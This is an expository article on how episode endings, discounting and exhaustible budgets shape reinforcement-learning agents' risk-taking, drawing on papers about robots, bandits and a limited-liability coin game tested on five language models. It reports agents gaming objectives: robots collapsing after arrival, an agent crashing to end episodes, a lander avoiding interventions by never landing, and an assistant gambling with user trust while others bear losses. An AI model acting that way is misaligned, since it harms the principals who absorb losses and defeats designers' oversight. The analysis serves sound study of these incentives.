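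Discounting and random termination give the same mean return but a different spread, so they are not equivalent under a risk-averse objective. Suppose an agent can have 5 now or 6 on the next step, with γ = 0.9. Under discounting, the later reward is a certain 5.4, so the agent waits, however risk-averse it is. Under random termination, waiting gives a 90% chance of 6 and a 10% chance of nothing. The mean is still 5.4, but under exponential utility with λ = −0.5 this gamble is equivalent to a certain 3.86, so the agent takes the 5.

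Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Their entropic risk measure is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with β in place of −λ, so a larger β means more risk aversion. In one example, Su and colleagues use a single state and a single action with a reward of −0.2 per step. They compare a discount factor of 0.9 with a 0.9 chance of continuing. The formula gives these values:

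| β | Value with discounting | Value with random termination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −2.21 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −2.68 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −6.06 |

The discounted return is always −2, so risk aversion does not change its value. With random termination, a few episodes last very long and accumulate large losses. Once β exceeds about 0.53, the penalty for each extra step grows faster than the probability of reaching that step shrinks, and the value falls to minus infinity.

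Discounting also makes this kind of risk aversion fade over time, because it shrinks the stakes of later gambles. At λ = −0.1, an agent prefers a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 if the reward comes immediately. If either reward would come 22 steps later and γ is 0.9, the stakes are about a tenth as large and the agent prefers the gamble. Its best policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state. Su and colleagues proved that a single unchanging policy can be optimal for this objective when total reward is undiscounted and the episode is sure to end eventually. In *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns such policies from experience, without being given the probabilities in advance.

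A designer who wants a risk-averse agent and expects real breakdowns should therefore model the breakdowns explicitly instead of relying on the discount factor.

### Harm that falls after the end

Pardo and colleagues reduced the end effect to a two-state task. The agent starts in a safe state, where it receives no reward. It can jump once, for a reward of 1, into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. If m steps remain after the jump, the total reward is 1 − m, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, when no penalties follow. If the learner treats the time limit as a truncation with γ = 0.99, the trap has a value of −100 and a jump is worth 1 − 99 = −98 at any time.

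A recent experiment with simulated robots shows the same effect in agents that can choose when the episode ends. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained robots to reach a target position. The name comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long events take to happen. The original version of their objective penalises each step before arrival and ignores everything afterwards, so the agent gains by arriving as fast as possible.

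A simulated humanoid trained this way lunged at the target at full speed and collapsed on arrival. With the largest network, it reached the target in every test episode but spent almost none of the 1,000 steps there. A robot arm pushing a cube also hit it so hard that the cube shot past the target. A four-legged robot overshot too, but it could turn round and come back, and it still spent more than 800 steps at the target. How much the same incentive harms performance can therefore depend on whether the robot can recover.

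Larger networks did not fix the problem, because they only got better at an objective that did not account for the fall. As the network grew from 4 layers to 32, the humanoid's success rate rose from below 40% to 100%, but the time it spent at the target stayed negligible.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then changed what counted as arrival, requiring the robot to stay at the target for k steps in a row. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the target. They also proved a lower bound on the expected time there:

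time at target ≥ (1 − p)(H − E[T])

H is the length of the test episode, and T is the time at which the required stay begins, capped at H. p is the probability of being away from the target at a later step, using the step where that probability is highest. In tests with a smaller network, p for the humanoid was close to 1 up to k = 8, then fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. For the arm, p was down to about 0.30 at k = 4, because a cube at rest tends to stay where it is. The required stay must be long enough for the harm to show up before the reward calculation stops, and that length depends on the task.

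### How large a terminal penalty needs to be

Designers often try to discourage dangerous behaviour by adding a penalty when it ends the episode. Let V be the expected return from continuing safely. Suppose a risky action earns an extra g but has a probability p of ending the episode at once with a penalty L. The safe action is worth V and the risky one is worth

g + (1 − p)V − pL

The risky action is worse if p(V + L) is greater than g, so the penalty must satisfy

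L > g/p − V

If the episode ends early, the agent receives the penalty and loses the reward it would have gone on to collect. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 3 but has a 5% chance of ending the episode. The shortcut lowers the agent's expected return only if these two losses total more than 60, which is the gain g divided by the probability p. The more reward is still to come, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

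| Expected return from continuing, V | Smallest penalty that removes the advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 80 | None |
| 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 0 | 60 |
| −20 | 80 |

A penalty of 25 would stop the agent from taking the shortcut when V is 40, but not near a time limit, when little reward remains. It would also fail if per-step penalties made continuing the episode worse than ending it. The penalty would also have to be larger if accidents were rarer. If the shortcut had only a 1% chance of ending the episode, g/p would be 300.

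A very large failure penalty can instead make an agent avoid useful tasks. Suppose a task returns 40 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in an unavoidable failure with a penalty of 500. Its expected return is 36 − 50 = −14, so an agent that can quit with a return of zero will do so. The agent is still risk-neutral about return, but the designer has made the penalty for failure much larger than the reward for success.

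### Endings caused by behaviour

Sometimes the end comes from a person who loses patience. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who may stop a self-driving car. Each action has a cost to the passenger that the agent can't see, and these costs build up. At step h, the probability that the passenger ends the episode is

logistic(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b)

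If b is 5, for example, a passenger with no complaints has a 0.7% chance of stopping the car at each step. This rises to 12% when the costs reach 3 and to 50% when they reach 5. The harm done by another mistake therefore depends on what the car has already done. If every cost is zero, the chance of stopping is constant and the model reduces to ordinary discounting.

Tennenholtz and colleagues had their agent estimate the hidden costs from both the steps where it was stopped and the far more numerous steps where it wasn't. Its policy takes the running total of costs as an extra input. The agent also multiplies future value by the estimated chance of continuing, so the discount factor changes with its behaviour.

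They tested the method on a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one version, the passenger dislikes the car collecting coins. In another, five people marked when they would have stopped the car, and a model fitted to their 512 stops simulated the passenger. They also used simple versions of Atari games with made-up dislikes. The table gives average reward over five runs, excluding any penalties.

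| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human stops | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Standard with fixed terminal penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Learned costs with fixed terminal penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Learned costs without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The method that learns the costs did better than the standard method on all four of these tasks and on two others. A fixed penalty gave mixed results, as expected from the calculation above, because no single penalty suits every state. Without the changing discount, the method that learns the costs did worse than the standard one on two of the four tasks.

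Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true while the expected future reward is positive. The agent avoids coins only because they may shorten the drive, so it has little reason to avoid them in the last few steps before a fixed time limit. The model also allows negative costs, which let good behaviour make up for earlier mistakes. An agent could therefore do something the passenger dislikes and then behave well enough to continue the drive.

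An agent that learns only to avoid being stopped may not learn the task at all. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied learners whose only signal was a reward of −1 when a supervisor pressed an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander if it came down too fast near the ground. A successful landing and a flight that never approached the ground both scored 0, and a lander trained with an existing method learned to stay in the air. Pronovost and colleagues got the lander to complete its task by starting from a policy that already encoded some knowledge of landing and penalising departures from it.

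Engineers who train legged robots use termination to enforce limits on torque, posture and similar quantities. Ending the episode at every violation can make the robot too cautious to explore. *CaT* (2024) instead assigns each violation a termination probability proportional to its size relative to the largest recent violations. Suppose the maximum probability for a constraint is 0.5 and the robot's violation is half the recent maximum. The termination probability is then 0.25, so if the expected future return is 40, the violation reduces it by 10. The simulator doesn't need to reset, because the termination is applied only in the learner's calculation of future reward.

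*SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same rule with a maximum probability of 1 for hard constraints. For soft constraints, the maximum rises during training, so the robot can discover agile movements before it has to perform them safely. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smooths the rule by multiplying the discount factor by exp(−λ × total violation), where λ now sets how strict the rule is. With λ = 2 and a total violation of 0.1, the next state counts for 82% of its usual value. Real terminations still set the future value to zero, and time limits still count as truncations. *LoComposition* (2026) reports that researchers have extended random termination from legged robots to simulated humanoids with muscles.

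All these methods work by taking away future reward, so they deter violations only when the robot's expected future return is positive. If per-step penalties make that return negative, a higher chance of termination becomes a benefit, and the rule encourages the violations it was meant to prevent.

### Counting what happens after a reset

Most learners ignore the new episode that begins after the old one ends. This is still true with truncation, which counts the reward the agent would have earned by continuing from its last state, not the reward from a fresh start. But a robot training in the real world may crash, recover and keep driving, and a learner can count the reward the robot earns after the crash.

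Suppose a fresh start has a value of V₀ and comes d steps after the end. Ending the episode now leaves the agent with γᵈV₀ instead of nothing, so the penalty needed to prevent the shortcut becomes

L > g/p − V + γᵈV₀

If V and V₀ are both 40, γ is 0.99 and recovery takes 38 steps, a fresh start is worth about 27. The penalty needed for the shortcut in the table above then rises from 20 to about 47. An agent whose expected return from continuing is only 10 gains by crashing on purpose to end the episode, unless the penalty is more than about 17.

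Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, tested the effect of counting reward earned after a collision, using one-tenth-scale racing cars. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, which takes about 38 steps on average on one of the simulated tracks. Treating the collision as a termination excludes all the reward the car earns afterwards. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty because it adds to the penalty in the reward function. Their method counts the later reward but discounts it by the actual recovery time, so a 38-step delay at γ = 0.99 reduces its value by about a third.

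They compared several targets in simulation. Some versions also used reward centering, which subtracts a running average from each reward to keep the value estimates from becoming too large. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision within 500 steps.

| What the learner counts after a collision | Short track | Moscow circuit | Oschersleben circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 87% | 73% |
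| Nothing, with reward centering | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Later reward, as if recovery took one step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Later reward, discounted by actual recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| The same, with reward centering | 3% | 30% | 33% |

When the learner's calculation treated recovery as almost instant, the cars drove too aggressively and crashed in every test, as expected from the incentives. The incentives don't explain why cars also crashed in most tests in the first row, where the learner loses all reward after a collision and so has the strongest reason to avoid one. Honda and colleagues found that this learner's value estimates were too smooth to capture the sudden drop in value just before a crash. Counting reward after the crash made the drop shallower and easier to learn.

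The full method crashed least and earned the most reward on all three tracks. Counting the later reward without reward centering, however, led to more crashes than the ordinary terminal target on both long circuits. With a different learning algorithm, the new target and reward centering together raised the return on two tracks and lowered it on the third. On a real track, the full method's car averaged 2.0 metres per second against 1.4 for the terminal version, though each method had only one training run.

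The approach also assumes that the car can recover. If a crash destroys the car, there is no later reward to count, so treating the collision as a termination is correct.

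## Budgets that can run out

In some tasks, the agent's rewards determine how long it can continue. A trading program that loses its capital has to stop trading, and an assistant that annoys its user loses the user. When rewards add to a budget, losses reduce it, and the episode ends at zero, the agent has opposing incentives. Limited liability encourages it to gamble, because it can't lose more than it has, but the prospect of future reward encourages it to play safe, because it collects none after running out.

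### Rewards that add to the budget

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, built a model with both effects. The agent starts with a budget b and plays for a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks an action, which leads to an outcome with a reward r. The reward adds to the budget, and the episode ends if the budget reaches zero. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has:

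counted reward = max(r, −b)

new budget b′ = b + max(r, −b)

The agent knows the odds of every outcome and maximises its expected return, meaning the total of the counted rewards. With budget b, the value of an action a is

Q(b, a) = E[max(r, −b)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) V(b′)

The sum runs over all positive budgets b′, and V(b′) is the expected return from the next round onward if the agent plays as well as possible. The same value can be written as

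Q = mean reward + mean loss beyond the budget + (chance of surviving the round × average value of continuing)

The limited-liability term is the mean loss beyond the budget. It is never negative and is largest for actions that can lose much more than the budget. The last term, the survival term, is larger for actions that keep the agent from running out of budget.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent can flip a fair coin for +10 or −10. The coin's mean reward is 0, but a loss of 10 counts as a loss of only 1, so half the time the agent avoids a loss of 9. Limited liability therefore adds 4.5 to the coin's value. The agent is risk-neutral about its counted return. It has no target to reach and, unlike a starving forager, gains nothing from survival except the chance to collect more reward.

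### The coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this coin in a small game. The agent starts with a budget of 1 and plays three rounds, in each of which it either takes a sure payment of 1 or flips the coin. The coin's mean payoff is 0, so an agent with unlimited funds would take the sure payment every time.

Backward induction gives the best policy. It first values the choices in the last round, where there is no future to consider, then uses those values to work out the round before. The table shows the expected final budget for the situations that matter. Because the starting budget is fixed, ranking choices by final budget gives the same order as ranking them by return.

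| Rounds left | Budget | Sure payment now | Coin now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 13.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.875 |

In the last round, an agent with a budget b of 10 or less ends with b + 1 if it takes the payment and with an average of (b + 10)/2 if it flips the coin, so flipping is better when b is below 8. With two rounds left and a budget of 11, flipping leads to 21 or 1. An agent with 21 then takes the sure payment and ends with 22, while an agent with 1 flips again and ends with an average of 5.5, so flipping in the first of the two rounds gives an average of 13.75.

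In the first round, flipping the coin leaves the agent with a budget of 11 half the time and zero otherwise. A budget of 11 with two rounds left is worth 13.75, so flipping is worth 13.75/2 = 6.875. The sure payment leaves a budget of 2, which is worth 6.5 with two rounds left, so the agent should flip.

Each option's return is the sum of its mean reward, the loss that someone else absorbs, and its continuing value. The coin's return is 0 + 4.5 + 0.5 × 2.75 = 5.875, and the sure payment's is 1 + 0 + 4.5 = 5.5. Flipping the coin lowers mean reward by 1 and continuing value by 3.125, but the 4.5 of loss that someone else absorbs more than makes up for both.

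An agent that follows this plan ends with nothing in 62.5% of games. If it took the sure payment every time, it would end with 4.

The coin loses its appeal in longer games. Suppose n rounds remain and the agent compares taking the payment every time with flipping once and then taking the payment every time. With a budget of at most 10, the expected final budgets are

All safe: b + n

One flip, then safe: (b + 10 + n − 1)/2

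The flip is better only if the budget b plus the number of rounds left n is below 9. With a budget of 1, that means fewer than 8 rounds left. With 10 rounds left, flipping once gives an average of 10, while safe play gives 11.

The bound leaves out plans with more than one flip, but full backward induction gives the same result for the opening move. With a budget of 1, flipping the coin is strictly better than taking the sure payment when one, three or five rounds are left. The two options tie at two, four, six, seven and eight rounds, and flipping is strictly worse with nine or more. Most of the ties occur because the agent can do equally well by taking the payment first and flipping later.

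A larger budget can make the agent less careful. With two rounds left, the sure payment is better at a budget of 10, but the coin flip is better at 11. A lost flip ends the game at 10, whereas at 11 it leaves the agent with 1, just enough to play the last round with almost nothing to lose. The sure payment becomes strictly better again at 15.

The value of playing on can also fall as the budget rises. An agent with a budget of 1 expects to gain 4.5 in the last round, while an agent with 8 expects to gain only 1 because it has more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that in the last round of any such game, a larger budget never increases the expected further return.

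### Three regimes and their conditions

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved general results for large budgets, for low budgets with long horizons, and for low budgets with short ones.

The agent picks the action with the highest mean reward if its budget covers the largest possible loss in every remaining round, because it then can't run out and limited liability never applies. This sufficient budget falls as the rounds pass. In the coin game, it is 30 with three rounds left and 10 in the last round. Such a budget exists whenever rewards are bounded, but the agent may switch to the highest-mean action at a much lower budget. In the last round of the coin game, it switches at 8.

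With a low budget and a long horizon, the agent can prefer the action most likely to keep it in play, even if that action earns less. Let β be the smallest amount by which the safest action improves the chance of surviving the next round, compared with any other action at any low budget. Let ε be the most immediate reward the agent gives up by choosing it. Let V_max and V_min be the values of continuing from the best and worst positive budgets. The agent chooses the safest action if

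β ≥ (ε + V_max − V_min) / V_max

V_max grows with the horizon. If an agent can recover from a low budget in a few rounds, the gap between V_max and V_min stays modest, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so even a tiny improvement in survival is worth having.

But the agent must be able to climb reliably from the lowest budget. Suppose every action carries some danger, so that an agent starting there survives only 40% of the time however well it plays. Over a long horizon, V_min is then about 40% of V_max, and the right-hand side approaches 0.6. The result would apply only if the safest action improved survival by 60 percentage points in a single round. A long horizon alone doesn't satisfy the condition, although the agent may still prefer safety when the condition fails.

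The same paper gives an example with a safe action of this kind, in which an AI assistant chooses among three answers and its budget represents the user's trust. A safe answer always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. An extreme answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5.

In the last round, with a budget of 10, the counted means are 1, 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer, as it would at any budget below 50. Over a long horizon, it gives safe answers until it has built some trust, then switches to moderate ones. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

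A rough calculation shows why the horizon has to be so long. An assistant with low trust can gain 10 units from one extreme answer or from ten safe ones. The extreme answer saves nine rounds, which the assistant can later use for moderate answers worth 7 each, or 63 in total. But it also carries a 5% chance of losing all future reward. The expected loss exceeds 63 once that future reward is more than 63/0.05 = 1,260, which takes about 180 rounds at 7 each.

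Another version of the low-budget result looks at survival to the end of the game. If an action gives a probability P of lasting until the horizon and an average return of ν in the games that last, its value is

Q = Pν − (1 − P)b

An agent that runs out loses exactly its budget, so when the budget is small, running out is a small loss in itself. The agent has reason to avoid it only because of the later reward included in ν. In the coin game, flipping first lowers the chance of lasting from 50% to 37.5%. With a budget of 1, this adds only 0.125 to the expected loss from running out, while Pν rises from 6 to 6.5.

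With a low budget and a short horizon, the agent prefers the action with the best upside. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure an action's upside, U, as its average reward with every loss replaced by zero. The coin has an upside of 5 and the sure payment has an upside of 1. Suppose the budget is low enough that any losing outcome would end the game. The agent then chooses the action with the greatest upside, g, over another action a if

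U(g) − U(a) ≥ V_max · P(a wins) − V_min · P(g wins) + b

In the last round, V_max and V_min are zero, so the difference in upside only has to be at least as large as the budget. For the coin game, this guarantees that the agent flips at budgets up to 4, although flipping is better at budgets up to 8. In the first round of the three-round game, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5, so the condition fails even though flipping is the best choice. The inequality is therefore sufficient for gambling but not necessary.

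They also solved a problem with ten randomly generated actions and outcomes ranging from −20 to +20, and found the same pattern. With a small budget and a short horizon, the agent earned more than the best action's ordinary mean because it didn't bear its full losses. With a small budget and a long horizon, it earned less because it chose safer actions.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the action with the best upside risk-seeking and the action with the best chance of survival risk-averse, so their survival results are about avoiding termination. The terms usually concern variability around the same mean, and the two usages can disagree. If the sure payment were 6 instead of 1, it would have a greater upside than the coin and would count as risk-seeking. If an agent with a budget of 1 had to choose between a certain loss of 1 and the coin, flipping the coin would maximise its chance of survival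 and would count as risk-averse.

### Learning the odds without going broke

The agent in this model already knows the odds. An agent that has to learn them from experience faces a harder problem, because each experiment uses up part of the budget it needs for the next one.

The standard model of learning by experiment is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at an unknown rate, and the learner has to balance trying new arms against using the one that has paid best. In *Open Problem* (2019), Filipo Perotto and three colleagues added a budget that can run out and called this version the survival bandit. They asked how to measure success when the goal is both high reward and a low chance of ruin, whether existing methods for budgets or risk aversion would apply, and what strategy would be best.

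Methods for budgeted and risk-averse bandits don't easily apply to survival bandits. In an ordinary budgeted bandit, each pull uses up some of the budget, so the learner can only decide how to spend it. In a survival bandit, good choices refill the budget, and the learner may never run out. Risk-averse bandits penalise variable arms but have no budget, so the penalty doesn't depend on how much the learner has left.

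Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, studied the simplest case, in which each pull wins or loses 1. This is the old problem of the gambler's ruin. If an arm wins with probability p above one half, the chance that a learner with budget b can pull it forever without going broke is

1 − ((1 − p)/p)ᵇ

With b = 10 and p = 0.55, this is about 87%. If p is one half or less, ruin is certain in the long run.

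They then simulated ten arms with winning probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. They ran each method 2,000 times, with a starting budget of 10 and up to 5,000 rounds per run.

| Method | Share of runs that survived |
|---|---|
| Always pull the best arm | 0.86 |
| Best average so far, with a random arm 10% of the time | 0.37 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.36 |
| Best average so far | 0.35 |
| UCB1 | 0.25 |
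| Pull arms at random | 0.12 |

Thompson sampling picks each arm with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. UCB1 picks the arm with the highest plausible average, which makes it try every arm many times at the start. This early exploration is useful when the learner can't run out of budget. Here the budget could run out, and UCB1 survived no more often than a learner that always pulled the worst of the arms with a positive mean.

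Perotto and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that simple methods survive better than theoretically optimal ones, because Thompson sampling, one of the optimal methods, survived about as often as the simple ones. The simple methods did score better on a combined measure of reward and ruin. The clearest result is that most of the ruin came from not knowing the odds, since a player who knew the best arm from the start was ruined much less often than any of the learners.

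When every pull wins or loses 1, the arm with the highest mean is also the safest. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) also allows a reward of 0, so the arm with the highest mean may not be the safest. Its main example is a medical trial in which an ethics committee sets in advance how much harm to patients would stop the trial.

An arm's mean reward is the chance of +1 minus the chance of −1, but its risk of exhausting the budget depends on the ratio between those chances. One simulation has three arms, a starting budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. The fast arm gives +1 with probability 0.5 and −1 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 0.1. The slow arm usually gives 0, but gives +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 0.05. The third arm loses on average.

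A player who knew these odds and always pulled the fast arm would go broke with probability (0.4/0.5)⁹, or about 13%, and would collect about 1,730 on average. Always pulling the slow arm would cut the risk to 0.2% but bring in only about 1,000. Starting with the slow arm and switching to the fast one at a budget of 30 raises the average return to about 1,970. Reaching that budget takes about 420 rounds, after which the fast arm has only about a 0.1% chance of ruining the player. So even a player who cares only about average return should start with the arm that has the lower average reward. Riou and colleagues describe the general strategy as maximising the chance of survival until the danger has passed, and then maximising reward.

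They also noted that if no round can lose more than 1, an agent with a budget larger than the number of rounds left can't be ruined. An agent that knows the horizon can use this to decide when to stop being careful. Jarne Ornia and colleagues extended this observation into their large-budget result.

A learner that doesn't know the odds can't follow the ideal plan. Riou and colleagues proved that for any learner, there is a set of arms on which another learner would do better by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit, the reward lost to early mistakes becomes negligible over a long run, but in a survival bandit, an early mistake can raise the chance of ruin, after which the learner earns no more reward.

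One compromise is a learner that no other can beat on every problem. It divides its budget equally between the arms and abandons an arm once that arm has lost its share. The chance of ruin is therefore the product of the chances that each arm loses its share. With 3 units for each of the three arms, this is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. A player who already knows to pull the slow arm has only a 0.2% risk of ruin, so almost all of the learner's risk comes from having to find out which arm to pull.

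With fixed shares, the learner may abandon a good arm after a few unlucky pulls and never return to it. The full method therefore gives every arm a new, larger allowance whenever the budget has grown enough. In 200 simulated runs, the full method ran out of budget in 4.5%, compared with 10% for UCB and 30% for a version of Thompson sampling. The fixed-share version ran out in 5.5%, only two more runs, but it collected less reward because it often stayed with a poorer arm.

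None of these simulations produces the last-round gambling seen in the coin game. When rewards are −1, 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, a loss can never exceed the budget, so the limited-liability term is always zero. Only the survival term remains, and it makes the agent cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues added losses larger than the budget, which make the agent seek risk.

### When someone else bears the loss

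Most AI agents act for someone else, whom economists call the principal. If an agent's losses stop at its budget but the principal must pay the rest, the two can disagree about which risks to take, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents and points out that the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be legally liable for what the agent does.

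The coin game shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the principal pays every loss in full. If the agent always takes the sure payment, both gain 3. If the agent follows its own best plan, its expected gain is 5.875 and the principal's is 0.25. The difference of 5.625 is the average loss that the agent causes but doesn't count in its own gain.

Penalising the bad outcome more heavily does little in the model. An agent with a budget of 1 can lose only 1, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. A larger penalty can matter at higher budgets, because it can ruin an agent that would have survived the smaller one. If the coin's −10 becomes −1,000, an agent with 11 no longer gains by flipping. The value of the opening flip then falls from 6.875 to 6.5, the same as taking the sure payment first. The best plan still includes one flip during the three rounds, because that is worth 6.5 and safe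 play is worth 4.

This problem arises only if the agent's objective stops at zero. The designer of the reward function can often leave losses uncapped, so that the agent's final reward is −10 even if it had only 1. The coin would then never be worth flipping. This remedy isn't available if the agent optimises the balance of a real account, or if it reasons for itself that nothing after the end can affect it.

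Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding good outcomes instead of penalising bad ones. They assume that the principal sees only outcomes, not actions, and can add a bonus that depends on the outcome and the current budget. They prove that some bonus can rule out a given bad outcome if the agent has a safe action that shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. In the assistant example, only the safe answer produces a neutral reaction from the user. In the last round, with a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction makes the safe answer better than the extreme one.

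The bonus has to depend on the budget. If the assistant received the extra 8 regardless of how much trust it had left, the safe answer would be worth 9, and even an assistant with plenty of trust would never give the moderate answer, which is worth 7. The principal therefore needs to know how much budget the agent has left and how many rounds it is planning for.

The paper's condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that if the safe answer weren't available, the principal couldn't rule out the worst reaction at low budgets, because the moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user. But the principal could offer a bonus for every reaction except the worst one. In the last round, with a budget of 10 and a bonus of 50, the moderate answer is worth 57 and the extreme answer 56.5. Any bonus above 40 makes the moderate answer worth more. The bonus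 works because it gives the assistant something to lose. The drawback is that the principal has to offer more than 40 to prevent a bad outcome that had only a 5% chance of happening.

The principal and the agent can also disagree because they have different planning horizons. A principal may care about years of use while the agent plans only for the next few rounds, perhaps because longer planning takes too much computation. Giving the agent a longer horizon makes it safer at low budgets. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the agent's current value divided by the difference in survival between the safe and risky actions, so the horizon has to be very long if the risky action is only slightly more dangerous.

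A longer horizon only postpones the problem if the agent still treats its end as final, because the agent will again have little future reward to lose in the last few rounds. Treating the end as a truncation helps more. Suppose surviving the last round of the coin game is worth a further W. The sure payment is then worth b + 1 + W, and the coin is worth (b + 10 + W)/2. With a budget of b = 1, the agent prefers the sure payment whenever W is above 7.

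A budget that can run out can make an assistant too cautious. If the assistant plans for hundreds of rounds and starts with little trust, it will give many safe answers worth 1 before it risks a moderate answer worth 7. A principal who wants useful answers from the start might prefer a shorter horizon and a larger initial budget of trust.

### Five language models play the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models and asked each for its first move. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer without that step. Newer models have since replaced all five.

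| Game and instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, "spend as much time computing as you need" | All chose the coin | Both chose the sure payment |
| 3 rounds, answer quickly without thinking | All chose the sure payment | Not part of the comparison |
| 10 rounds, as much time as needed | All chose the sure payment | Both chose the sure payment |

In both games, the reasoning models that had time to think chose as the theory predicts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that models need enough reasoning to discover that their losses are limited, and that less reasoning makes them look risk-averse. They present the test as an illustration, print one answer for each model and prompt, and don't claim statistical significance.

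The answers give another reason for caution, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may have chosen the sure payment after reading the rules differently, not because they failed to work out the best policy. Under the prompt's rules, a model that lost a flip would "need to pay up" 10 dollars, and the game would stop if it ran out of money. The prompt didn't specify whether the model would still owe the other 9. In their answers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that the debt disappears. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash put the losing balance at −9 dollars, and if the debt is real, the sure payment is the right choice in a game of any length.

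Some of the matching answers also came from faulty reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the coin after calculating that a loss would leave it with −9 dollars, which should have led it to choose the sure payment. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but valued a last-round flip at zero, although the limited loss makes the flip worth 4.5 dollars to a player with 1 dollar. It applied the limit correctly in the three-round game, where the same mistake would have led it to choose the sure payment. Its switch from the coin to the sure payment in the longer game is therefore weak evidence that it was weighing limited liability against survival.

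The prompt also described each model as a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns. A correct answer shows that a model can solve the problem when asked, not that training has given it a tendency to gamble when its own budget of money, time or computation is running low. Testing for such a tendency would require many runs of an agent spending a real budget, with clear rules about who bears losses beyond it and no instruction to maximise returns.

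## Thresholds, win-or-lose rewards and best-of-many scoring

In the coin game, the agent's return was the money it gained, except that its losses stopped at zero. Many designers use a reward that follows the outcome much less closely, rewarding a win but not its margin, or a correct answer but not an honest "I don't know". The agent's attitude to money, points or mistakes then depends on how the designer converted them into reward.

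### The gambler's problem

A gambler has 50 units and wants 100. On each bet, the gambler stakes a whole number of units and either wins or loses that amount. Reaching 100 earns a reward of 1 and going broke earns 0, so the expected return is the chance of reaching 100. The problem is a standard example in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The table compares two simple strategies.

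| Chance of winning each bet | Stake everything | Stake one unit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | About 1.6 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Almost 1 |

*The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple reason for this. The gambler ends with 100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the average final sum divided by 100. When the chance of winning a bet is 0.4, each unit staked loses 0.2 on average. Staking all 50 once loses 10 on average and leaves 40. With one-unit bets, the game lasts about 250 rounds, which is enough to lose nearly everything on average. When the chance is 0.6, each unit staked gains 0.2 on average, so 250 rounds of one-unit bets bring the average final sum close to 100.

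Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called the aggressive strategy bold play. The gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts their proof that no strategy does better when the odds are unfavourable. Other strategies can do equally well. For example, a gambler with 51 units and a target of 100 can stake 49, or can first stake the one unit above 50 and, if it loses, bet the remaining 50. Dubins also showed that bold play may not be the best strategy if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's money, even if that chance always stays below one half.

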